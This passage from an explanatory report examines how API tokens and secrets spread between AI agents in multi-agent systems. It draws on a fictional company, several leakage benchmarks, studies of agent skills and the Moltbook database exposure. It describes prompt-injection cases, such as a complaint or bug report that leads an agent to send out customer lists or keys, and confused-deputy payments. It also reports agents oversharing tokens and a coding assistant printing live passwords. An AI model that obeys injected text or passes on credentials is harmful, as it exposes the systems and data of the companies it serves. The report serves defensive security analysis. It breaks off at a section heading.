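# API tokens and code shared between AI agents, and the risk to enterprise systems

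## What AI agents, API tokens and an attack surface are

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can read files, run code and call other systems, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, pay invoices and keep servers running. For each of these jobs, the agent needs access to a business system through its API (application programming interface), the part that other programs call. It usually gets access with a token, a string of characters that authenticates the caller. Researchers also use "token" in an unrelated sense, for the word fragments that a language model processes.

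A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, files or shared memory while they work. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a small one as a test case, an investment assistant in which one agent takes the customer's request and delegates parts of it to two others. One of these reads financial news, and the other trades stocks and runs code. Agents in such systems need to share information, but they can also share tokens and code that they should not. An agent may paste its token into a message so that another agent can finish a task, or it may hand over a script, which the second agent then runs with its own access. An intruder who controls one agent may therefore get into systems that agent was never meant to reach.

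Larkfield, a fictional company, sells scheduling software and runs five agents. Each agent has tokens for three systems, and no two agents have tokens for the same system. All five can message one another and write to a common folder.

| Agent | Systems that its tokens open | Text that it reads from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Support | help desk, support mailbox, customer accounts | customers' emails and tickets |
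| Sales | sales database, sales mailbox, contract-signing service | prospects' emails and attachments |
| Coding | code repository, bug tracker, package registry | public bug reports, open-source code |
| Finance | ledger, payment service, payroll | suppliers' invoices |
| Deployment | cloud hosting account, production database, monitoring service | none directly |

Fifteen tokens open fifteen systems. Each agent on its own can touch three of them, a number that rises once agents pass tokens around.

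### How an agent calls a connected system

A connected system is any company service that an agent can call with a token. Suppose a customer asks Larkfield's support agent what happened to a complaint. The agent's model produces only text, so it cannot open a network connection to look up the complaint. The program around the model, called the harness, opens the connection instead. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines the harness as the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment.

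The call then runs as follows.

1. The harness gives the model a list of tools with a description of each, and the model picks one and writes down the details: look up ticket 4417 in the help desk.
2. The harness, or a program that it starts, turns this text into a web request, attaches the help-desk token and sends it.
3. The help desk checks the token. If the token is valid and covers the action, the data comes back; if not, an error does.
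4. The harness puts the reply into the model's context, which is the text that the model has in front of it when it writes its next step.

The cycle repeats until the task is done. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the cycle into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning in their survey of the field, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*. They point out that a small early error can grow into an action with large effects, because the intermediate steps already change things in the world.

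The token's location matters a great deal in step 2. A well-designed harness keeps the token out of the model's context. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, sold by their own company, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The model names only a connector (an entry for one outside service), and trusted software supplies the token. This kind of service is generally called a credential broker. In a poorly designed setup, the token is in the prompt or in a settings file that the agent can open, and the model can repeat it like any other text.

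Step 4 can bring in a token even when nobody put one in the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add an ability to an agent, in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. They found that agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the model's context. Printing a token while debugging is harmless on a private machine, but here it also shows the token to the model.

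### API keys, access tokens, refresh tokens and signing keys

A secret is any value that must stay confidential. Passwords are the familiar kind, but agents mostly work with others. The damage from a leak depends a good deal on the kind of secret. The properties that matter are its scope (the actions and data it permits), its lifetime, its intended recipient, and how easily its owner can revoke it. The values below are typical, but services differ.

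| Secret | Scope | Lifetime | Intended recipient | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | often everything that the account may do, unless the owner narrows it | often until someone deletes it | the service that issued it | simple at the service, though every program with the same key stops working |
| OAuth access token | the permissions in the original grant, or fewer | minutes to hours | the system that holds the data | depends on the system; some accept the token until it expires |
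| Refresh token | new access tokens under the same grant | days to months, sometimes open-ended | the authorization server only | simple at the authorization server, but access tokens already in circulation may live on |
| Signing key | any token that the issuer could create | months to years | nobody outside the issuer | replacement of the key, which can invalidate every token that it signed |

OAuth is a widespread framework for giving a program limited access without handing over a password. The owner of the data approves the request, an authorization server issues an access token, and the program presents that token to the system that holds the data. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (RFC 6750; Jones and Hardt, 2012) recommends that tokens have a lifetime of one hour or less, a restricted scope and a named audience, meaning the intended recipient. Its sample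 server reply contains both an access token valid for 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. An agent that copies the whole reply into a message passes on both. The access token expires within the hour, but someone with the refresh token can use it to get new access tokens for as long as the authorization server accepts it. Some servers also require the program to identify itself, which makes a stolen refresh token harder to use.

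A leaked signing key is a more serious risk than a leaked token. Jones and Hardt list forged and altered tokens among the threats, and they describe protecting tokens with a digital signature or a similar code that a system can check. This works only while the key is secret, because anyone who obtains it can write new tokens with any scope and expiry date the issuer could have given them.

API keys are the simplest of the four and probably the most awkward for agents, because they tend to combine a wide scope with a long life. OpenAI's guide advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared credentials, such as API keys and passwords. It also explains that stopping an agent does not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that cancelling the token does not stop work already under way.

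### Why possession is enough

Most of these tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can. The receiving system reads the token from the request's header and checks whether it is genuine, whether it has expired and whether it covers the action. It does not check whether the sender is the program that first received the token. Ordinary API keys generally work the same way, even when OAuth is not involved. The alternative is proof of possession, where the caller must also show that it holds a cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without that key.

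A careful issuer limits a bearer token's scope, audience and lifetime, which restrict what a copy of the token can do, where it works and for how long. Anyone who has a copy can use it within those limits unless the system adds a further check, such as a list of permitted network addresses.

Jones and Hardt wrote in 2012, chiefly with eavesdroppers in mind, and they require encryption between the program and the system it calls. Encryption protects the token in transit but not a copy that the program has stored elsewhere. They address one form of this second problem by warning against putting tokens into web addresses, because browsers and servers save addresses in histories and logs, from which an attacker might steal the tokens. An agent's conversation is a similar record, and in a multi-agent system it has more readers.

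### Channels between agents

A channel is any path by which content leaves one agent and becomes readable elsewhere. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, distinguishes seven channels: the final output to the user, messages between agents, the arguments an agent passes to a tool, the results the tool returns, shared memory, logs, and files. It classes messages between agents and shared memory as internal, and the other five as external because they cross the system's boundary, where companies usually have some filter.

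The same content can leave by several of these at once. If Larkfield's coding agent sends the deployment agent a token, the token is in the message. The harness may also record the message in a log, and either agent may save the token to memory, where it can turn up in an unrelated session a week later. In healthcare workflows that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation to the user, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record, which a check of only the final output would have missed.

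Frameworks differ in how widely they share content by default. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents with set roles, includes the full task context in messages between agents. They also report that in MetaGPT, a framework for writing software, every agent in the workflow can see the messages from every role. A token that one agent mentions once may therefore reach agents that don't need it.

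Outside platforms belong alongside the list of seven, which omits them. Two agents can use a public code repository, a forum or a document-sharing site as a channel whenever one can post there and the other can read the posts, even if their owner set up no link between them. A post is technically a tool call, so it could be classed under tool arguments, but the company doesn't control who reads it or whether copies survive after it is deleted.

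### Attack surface and reach

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, define a system's attack surface as all the ways an attacker could get into it and perhaps do harm. They sort these ways into methods (the functions that a program lets others call), channels (by which they mean only technical connections, such as network sockets) and data items (such as files). An attacker can get in directly, by calling a function, or indirectly, by writing to a file that the system reads later, such as one in Larkfield's common folder.

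Manadhata and Wing weigh each item by its damage potential relative to the effort an attacker must spend, so a function that runs with full administrator rights counts for more than one with ordinary rights. In their account, a large attack surface indicates that any existing flaws will probably take less effort to exploit and do more harm, but it doesn't prove that there are many flaws. They use the measure only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one operating system, so a company like Larkfield shouldn't expect an absolute score. It can still ask whether a change, such as letting the support agent write to the deployment agent, makes the surface larger or smaller.

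An agent's attack surface includes ordinary text. A model that reads a customer's email may act on the text, while a program that only stores the email does not. Every source in the right-hand column of the Larkfield table is therefore an entry point.

Reach is the set of systems and data that an intruder can access after taking control of an agent or token. OpenAI uses "reachable surface" for nearly the same thing and distinguishes it from the "effective blast radius", the harm that remains possible after security controls are applied. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person must approve each reply before it is sent. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and their contents could leave by other permitted routes.

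Attack surface thus describes how an intruder can get in, and reach describes how far they can get afterwards. Manadhata and Wing's measure partly combines the two, since it gives more weight to entry points with greater damage potential. At Larkfield, anyone with an email account can put text in front of the support agent, but that agent's tokens don't give access to anything that could stop the product from running. The deployment agent has tokens that could be used to take the whole service offline, though it reads nothing from outside. A channel between the two agents makes messages from the support agent a new entry point to the deployment agent. A token sent the other way adds a production system to the support agent's reach.

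### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a customer sends Larkfield a complaint which includes a line telling the assistant to attach the latest customer list to its answer. Larkfield's support agent opens the complaint only to summarise it, but attaches the list.

The weakness comes from step 4 of the tool call, where instructions and retrieved material are combined in one text and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025 and Microsoft has since patched. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Filters and better prompts help somewhat, but Kenney and colleagues note that no published defence fully prevents the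 attack, so a company has to plan for injections that succeed.

A confused deputy is a program led into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in a certain directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to write his debugging output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

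Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in the directory, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. He and his colleagues added a command for switching between the two, but some of their applications soon needed more than two sources. He preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the debugging file, and he had none for the billing records.

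An agent with tokens is in the same position as the compiler, except that almost any sentence can serve as the file name. Larkfield's sales agent cannot make payments, but it can forward a prospect's demand for a refund to the finance agent. If the finance agent pays, it uses its own token, so the ledger shows a properly authorised transaction.

The demand for such a payment may have contained a hidden command, which would be prompt injection, or the finance agent may simply have trusted a request from another Larkfield agent. No token was passed on in either case. Kenney and colleagues likewise note that, with their own product, an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an operation that is both authorised and destructive. Keeping tokens out of conversations stops other parties from copying them, but the finance agent still needs a separate check on whose request it is paying.

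## How tokens get into agent conversations and where copies remain

Conventional software gets its secrets from a secrets manager, a protected store that releases them to a few trusted programs. An agent's conversation is a much worse place for a token, because the systems around it are designed to store text and make it searchable. Kenney and colleagues describe a chain of five stages that a token can go through there. The table applies their chain to an API key for Larkfield's cloud hosting account. An engineer pastes the key into the coding agent's chat to get a stalled release moving, although the agent isn't supposed to have access to that account.

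| Stage | What happens in general | What happens to Larkfield's key |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | a reusable secret enters a message, prompt, source file or configuration | the engineer pastes it into the chat |
| Propagation | history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages duplicate it | the harness logs the message, and the agent writes the key into a script and a note |
| Trigger | an injected instruction, a malicious tool reply or an ordinary error leads to disclosure or misuse | a public bug report contains a hidden request for the agent's notes, and the agent posts them |
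| Execution | someone uses the token to read, change or delete data, or to move on to other systems | a stranger copies a disk from one of Larkfield's servers |
| Persistence | a long-lived token keeps working outside the session and the company's control | the key still works after Larkfield has shut the agent down |

The first two stages need no attacker, only an employee in a hurry and a harness that works as designed. The key may then go unused for months. Kenney and colleagues argue that a credential broker can rule out both stages, because most of the places that would store a copy of the key never receive it. They tested this in a small experiment with their own product. Researchers have studied the trigger stage the most, mainly in work on prompt injection.

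### Who puts the token in

Users often paste tokens because the agent can't finish the job without them. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 recorded sessions with a security-testing agent. In the typical leak, a user pastes a whole .env file (the plain-text file where developers keep a project's settings and keys) with a short request to continue from the failed run. The agent uses the key in its next tool call. OpenAI project keys came from 112 users, Anthropic keys from 19 and Amazon cloud keys from 8. Another 104 users pasted session tokens, mostly copied from a tool for inspecting web traffic, so many of those tokens probably belonged to the systems under test. The sessions come from a single product whose users work in security, so they are a poor guide to how often office staff paste tokens.

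Configuration files are a second source of tokens. Many agents connect to outside tools and data sources through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A small program called an MCP server sits between the agent and the service, and it usually needs a token. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes tying agents' logins to hardware, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that found 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

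The setup guides for popular MCP servers often tell developers to type the key into the configuration file. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, criticises this practice in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked when it found them.

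An agent that can read files may bring a key from a configuration file into the conversation. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) recounts a case from the security vendor NordLayer. A coding assistant had read entire configuration files in ten sessions. When it couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, it read out all the variables set on the computer, including live passwords. NordLayer's account is the only evidence for the case, but the behaviour is plausible for an agent looking for a missing setting.

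Tokens can also arrive from other agents. Gibson (2026), in *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments*, quotes Heino Gevers, a vice-president at the security company Mimecast, describing two ways this happens. In the first, an employee pastes a key into a shared Slack channel, and another department's assistant later indexes the channel, so the key ends up in a second team's tool history. In the second, an agent that handles new employees passes their data to a chain of other agents that create the accounts, and login details go with it at each step. Gevers offers no measurements, and his company sells security products. Benchmarks such as *AgentLeak* measure how often private data passes between agents.

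### Debug output in agent skills

Debug output is the most carefully measured way that tokens enter agent conversations. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, an open marketplace for skills.

They narrowed the sample in four steps.

1. A keyword search of each skill's instructions and code picked out 8,679 skills that mentioned something like a secret.
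2. A closer automated analysis reduced these to 3,156. It kept code that passed a secret to a function for printing, saving or sending data, for example, and instructions that mentioned a secret together with an action such as posting it.
3. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran each of the 3,156 skills in a sealed-off test environment stocked with fake keys. Every skill ran three times on its normal task and three times with a hostile instruction planted in the material that it processed. The fake keys carried markers, so the researchers could trace each leak to a skill.
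4. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They cleared 907, in which the secret went only where the skill's declared purpose required.

The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 security issues. The reviewers judged that 437 leaked secrets through carelessness and 83 were malicious. The careless skills accounted for 1,371 issues, and in 1,007 of those (73.5%) the secret appeared in debug messages or similar output. Another 249 were secrets written directly into the code or documentation. Most of the rest came from passing a secret somewhere exposed, such as a command line that other programs on the machine can read.

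A skill for Google Workspace printed an access token and a refresh token, presumably so that the developer could check that the login had worked. The framework passed that output to the model, so anyone who could talk to the agent could ask to see both tokens.

Chen and colleagues also report that the leaks in 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%) can be found only by reading the written instructions and the code together. For instance, the instructions may tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function, while the function forwards it to an address that the instructions never mention. However, only 309 of the 3,156 candidates had suspicious instructions in the second step, so at least 88 of the 397 cases were flagged by their code alone. A code scan can evidently flag such cases, but the instructions are then needed to tell a leak from legitimate use. The study also didn't test how many of these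 skills existing scanners would miss.

The 3.1% figure may well be too low for SkillsMP, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and couldn't follow a secret from one variable to another, and each test run stopped after two minutes. Other marketplaces may differ. The study also counted skills without weighting them by use, so a company can't use the figure to estimate how likely its own agents are to run a skill that leaks secrets.

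### Where the copies remain

Larkfield's engineer can delete the message containing the hosting key, but the key stays in the log, the script and the agent's note. The script goes into the code repository with the next commit. If the script fails, the error message may repeat the full command, and the harness then feeds that message back to the model.

An attack in 2025 gave some idea of how many copies of secrets accumulate on real machines. The Shai-Hulud 2 malware spread through JavaScript packages and collected secrets wherever a developer or an automated build installed an infected package. GitGuardian analysed the data collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and tool caches. GitGuardian considers its figures conservative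 because the malware didn't reach the folders where agents store their memory. More than half of the machines were build servers, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop.

Agents also create new kinds of copies. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. When a developer chose "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saved a rule in a settings file. If the rule recorded the exact command, it also recorded any password in it. The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for this file, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. It found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122, about 1%, contained at least one real secret. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

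Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the program configures Git, which tracks changes to code, to ignore the settings file. In his view, developers must have created and committed the exposed copies themselves. But according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, this doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine or a file that somebody has already committed. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and handoff notes.

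Scanners catch only some of these credentials. Two widely used ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, flagged 564 and 643 of the 1,122 files, and neither flagged 215 of them. They look mainly for recognisable key formats, so they can miss a password in a command if it is an ordinary word.

Deleting a copy doesn't disable the token. Chen and colleagues found that secrets developers had removed from their skills after a warning remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of the code maintained by other people. Owners need to revoke the token at the service that issued it, and many never do. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It suggests that companies hesitate because the same secret is built into so many programs that replacing it might break something.

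### What GitGuardian's count for 2025 can show

GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Its software detects some secrets by a fixed format, such as the prefix a provider puts on its keys. It uses context and machine learning to detect passwords and other secrets without a fixed format, and a further filter removes strings that only look like secrets.

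Kenney and colleagues list several choices that affect a count like this, including which formats the detectors cover, what qualifies as a secret and how the company treats duplicates. They also note that detection doesn't prove that a secret worked or that anyone misused it. GitGuardian's previous edition gave a figure of 23.8 million for 2024, but the 2026 edition shows about 21 million for the same year because the company reprocessed its old data with a stricter filter. Comparing the new total with the old edition's figure gives an increase of about 21% instead of 34%.

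Leaks have grown partly because there is more code. Public commits rose by about 43% in 2025, faster than the number of leaked secrets, so secrets per commit fell slightly. GitGuardian reports that secrets per repository have remained stable for years. The total still matters because an intruder needs only one working secret.

Two of the report's figures on AI are easy to misread. The report lists 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. These are keys that give access to AI services, and the count does not separate leaks by people from leaks by agents. The report also found secrets in 3.2% of commits that developers wrote with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. A person usually decides what to commit in either case, and by December the rate for Claude Code had come to match the rate for human authors.

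Public GitHub is also only a small part of what a company like Larkfield should worry about. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. In 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025, the secret had leaked entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian sells protection for these places, but it is plausible that internal repositories more often contain secrets, since people take less care where they don't expect strangers. None of these counts covers conversations between agents, but Moltbook provides a rare, if imperfect, example.

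### Moltbook, January and February 2026

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, modelled on the discussion site Reddit. It opened on 27 January 2026, and its founder said that AI had written all of its code. Each agent uses its own Moltbook token to post and comment through an API, and agents can also exchange private messages.

Four days after the launch, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the web page sent every visitor a key for Supabase, the service that hosted the database. Sending visitors this key is normal, and harmless as long as the database has rules for which rows each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key worked like an administrator's.

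The database contained about 1.5 million agent tokens, any of which could be used to take over an agent's account on Moltbook. It also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, stored without encryption. Some of them contained secrets for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text, so the flaw also exposed access to a company unconnected with Moltbook. The agent tokens got more attention than the OpenAI keys, although they gave access only to Moltbook.

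The repair took a little over three hours from the first contact. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that the table with agents' tokens is open |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables for agents, owners and administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook closes the private messages and several other tables |
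| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks these changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes them |

The maintainer responded quickly, but the private messages stayed open for two hours after the first report because each repair covered only the tables that someone had noticed. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently of Wiz, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else copied the data. Moltbook later reset its own tokens, but only OpenAI or the keys' owners could revoke the OpenAI keys.

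The write access was arguably the more serious problem. Wiz demonstrated it by changing the title and text of a live post. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, points out that agents read these posts, and that many of them run on OpenClaw, an agent framework with access to its users' files, passwords and online services. An intruder could have added an instruction to a popular post, and agents that trusted the post might have followed it. In terms of the five stages, the open database exposed stored secrets and offered a way to trigger the disclosure of others.

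Roytburg writes that such an instruction might reach millions of agents, which is probably an overestimate. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of the site's first 61 days, identified 175,036 different agents in the posts and comments it collected. Wiz reports no hostile edits but says the exposure raises questions about the integrity of everything on the site at the time.

### Whether agents shared the keys on their own

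Wiz says in its account of the database that the OpenAI keys were "shared between agents", but in its closing lessons it says that users shared them, believing the messages were private. Both can be true, because a person can write a message through an agent's account, though the two descriptions differ on whether a model or a human decided to send the keys.

Wiz's other findings make the human explanation hard to rule out. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was a model or a person with a script. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that even real agents on Moltbook followed owner-written configuration files that set their beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could therefore have told an agent to share a key instead of writing the message personally.

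*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats regular intervals between posts as a sign of an autonomous agent and irregular ones as a sign of human involvement. Moltbook's token reset tested this method, because an autonomous agent couldn't post again until its owner noticed the outage and logged it back in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular patterns, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports using the method on groups of accounts, but the method can't be used to identify who wrote a particular private message.

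Two scans of Moltbook's public posts also leave it unclear how many real credentials agents have shared. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents. The scan matched patterns, so some of these may be placeholders or made up. *Form Without Function* (2026) tried to validate what it found. It reports few matches, many of them expired or revoked, and it often lacked the context to tell whether generic keys and passwords were real.

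On Moltbook, working agents' accounts exchanged messages containing other companies' keys, and a single missing setting exposed those messages to everyone. The case doesn't establish that any model chose to send a key without a human instruction, or that a receiving agent ever used one. Wiz gives no count of the conversations with keys and has deleted the data it accessed. Only the sending agents' logs would show whether a key came from an owner's instruction or from a file the agent had opened by itself.

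## How secrets pass from one agent to another, and what filters stop

Wiz could not tell who or what had put the OpenAI keys into Moltbook's private messages. In a test environment, researchers can trace a secret from agent to agent because they plant it themselves, decide which agents may have it and record every message. In their tests, secrets often spread without any attacker.

Secrets usually pass from one agent to another when the first delegates part of a job. It has to explain the task in a message, which its model writes, and most frameworks don't limit what the message can contain. Leaving out a detail may make the task fail, whereas including too much rarely does, so long messages are safer for getting the work done.

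At Larkfield, a token could spread like this:

1. The support agent asks the deployment agent why a customer's data exports keep failing.
2. The deployment agent opens the production settings file to look up the time limit for exports. The file also contains the token for the production database, which this agent may hold.
3. The deployment agent asks the coding agent to raise the limit and pastes in the whole file for context.
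4. The coding agent makes the change and reports back to the support agent, quoting the message that explained the problem.

Two more agents now have the database token in their context, and both of them read text from strangers.

### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues built AgentLeak to measure this kind of oversharing. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a "vault" of typically 29 sensitive fields, such as diagnoses and account numbers. Two domain experts rated which fields the task needed, typically three. Any other vault field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak, even if no outsider could see it. The benchmark therefore measures unnecessary sharing, which the researchers distinguish from a breach.

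The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated to a worker, and obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs. To find leaks, they searched first for planted marker strings and then for known formats, such as social security numbers. Another language model then judged whether the text revealed a protected fact in other words.

| Where the leak occurred | Share of runs |
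|---|---|
| One agent: final output | 43.2% |
| Two agents: final output | 27.2% |
| Two agents: messages between them | 68.8% |
| Two agents: shared memory | 46.7% |
| Two agents: any of these three channels | 68.9% |

Adding the second agent reduced leaks in the final answer but increased leaks across the system as a whole. On average, the two internal channels leaked in 57.8% of runs, 2.1 times the rate for the final output. The reduction in the final answer may be partly due to the coordinator's more structured instructions, which the single agent did not get.

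In 2,076 of El Yagoubi and colleagues' 4,979 runs (41.7%), the final output was clean although a message or the shared memory contained a leak. About 3,430 runs leaked somewhere, so an audit of the final output alone would have passed roughly 60% of the runs that leaked. They write that such an audit misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs.

Attacks made little difference to how often runs leaked through messages. The rate was 69.3% with no attacker, 70.6% when an attacker could plant text in outside sources, and 66.3% when an attacker controlled part of the system. But in a smaller test of four frameworks, also without attackers, the rate was only 28–35%. The researchers attribute this gap to the attacks in the main test, though the main test's rate was 69.3% even without attacks. Something else in the set-up must have differed, so the overall rate of 68.8% is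 a poor estimate for any particular company's system.

The leak rate also varied by model. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. All five models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

In a separate set of attack-free scenarios in the benchmark, a filter on the final output cut output leaks from 48% to 1%, but the leak rate in internal messages stayed at 31% because the filter never received them. Instructing the agents to respect privacy reduced output leaks to 19%, but internal leaks only to 29%.

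El Yagoubi and colleagues then redacted the messages and memory themselves. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the extra failures occurred where agents legitimately needed to share data. The prototype masked the fields in the benchmark's vault, so it apparently started with a list of what to look for. A company rarely has such a list for its business data, though it may well have one for its tokens.

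### What changes with more agents

AgentLeak's main test used at most two agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) varied the topology, meaning which agents can message which others. They selected 485 AgentLeak scenarios in which agents actually coordinate and tracked one protected value in each, across the same seven channels. They ran every scenario in six arrangements, using the model Qwen3-32B and the framework LangGraph. None of the agents they added to the original two had permission to receive the value.

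The table gives the results without an attacker.

| Arrangement | Agents | Scenarios in which the value reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% (no added agents) |
| Coordinator and six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Peers, all connected | 4 | 45.6% |
| Peers, all connected | 7 | 44.1% |
| Peers, all connected | 10 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy with two sub-coordinators | 7 | 49.9% |

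With the strongest attacker, the rate in the hierarchy rose to 52.2%. The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere in the system stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all arrangements and levels of attack. The arrangement therefore had little effect on whether a value leaked, but a large effect on which agents received it. The zero for two agents follows from the definition, so it doesn't show that a pair of agents is safe.

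Increasing the number of peers from four to ten made no clear difference. However, the measure counts a scenario once, whether the value reached one added agent or all eight. It therefore doesn't show how many agents end up with a copy, the number that matters for an intruder's reach.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the value reached some unauthorised recipient in 84.3–86.0% of scenarios. By their definitions, every such case should also count as a leak somewhere, but the rate they report for that is only about 62%, and they don't explain the difference. The comparison between arrangements is probably more reliable than the absolute rates because it uses a single measure throughout.

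In scripted conversations of up to 20 turns, 188 of 311 first disclosures in messages, outputs, logs and files happened by the third turn. The riskiest turns were those in which one agent asked another to confirm, deny or restate a particular value. The protected value leaked in 25.9% of these turns, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind. Larkfield's coding agent might make such a request by asking whether an old database token is still current.

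Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested whether anyone could piece a value together from texts that didn't disclose it. Among 179,098 cases, the judging model flagged 550, and a manual check rejected all of them. The leaks came from agents that stated a value outright and from others that passed it on. A random token would be even harder to infer from context than the personal details in this test.

Two other studies that they summarise had similar findings. Liu and colleagues measured how much personal data an attacker could extract from agents' memory by repeated questioning. Denser and more centralised networks leaked more, as did agents closer to the attacker. In the MAGPIE benchmark, leakage reached 56% in negotiations between agents, even under explicit instructions not to disclose the information.

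### Why frameworks and models differ

The choice of framework, which companies make mainly for convenience, can affect leakage more than the arrangement of agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran their 485 scenarios in eight frameworks with the same model, prompts and tools, and let each framework coordinate the agents in its own way. Leakage ranged from 0.29% in Google's ADK to 43.38% in AutoGen, a 150-fold difference.

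The AutoGen, LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI frameworks leaked at rates between 21% and 43%, while Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK all stayed below 0.7%. The differences among the last four are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so they don't support a ranking. The study doesn't report task success rates for the eight frameworks. Some of the low leak rates may come from agents exchanging less information, which could also make those agents less useful.

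Results from the seven-agent hierarchy suggest one reason why frameworks differ. The value reached an added agent in 49.9% of LangGraph runs and 24.7% of AutoGen runs. Ogundoyin and Ikram separated runs in which an added agent was directly connected to the first agent to hold the value from those in which every added agent was at least two steps away.

| Distance to the nearest added agent | AutoGen | LangGraph |
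|---|---|---|
| One step | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Two or more steps | 2.8% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, a secret reaches the next agent only if the current one writes it into a new message. In LangGraph, later agents can read a shared record of the work, so a secret in that record stays available even if no agent repeats it. The researchers consider this explanation consistent with their data but unproven, because the frameworks also differ in other ways, such as scheduling.

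If it is right, a diagram of Larkfield's permitted messages would not reliably show where its tokens can go. Blocking messages from the deployment agent to the support agent would do little to keep tokens from passing between them if both read the same record.

Models differed almost as clearly. In the larger arrangements under LangGraph, the value reached an added agent in 57.1–65.8% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but in only 9.3–11.5% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. There is no general ranking of the arrangements by risk, because their order changed from one model to another. The hierarchy was worst with Qwen3-32B, for instance, but the other three models showed only small differences between the larger arrangements.

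### A filter that takes the recipient into account

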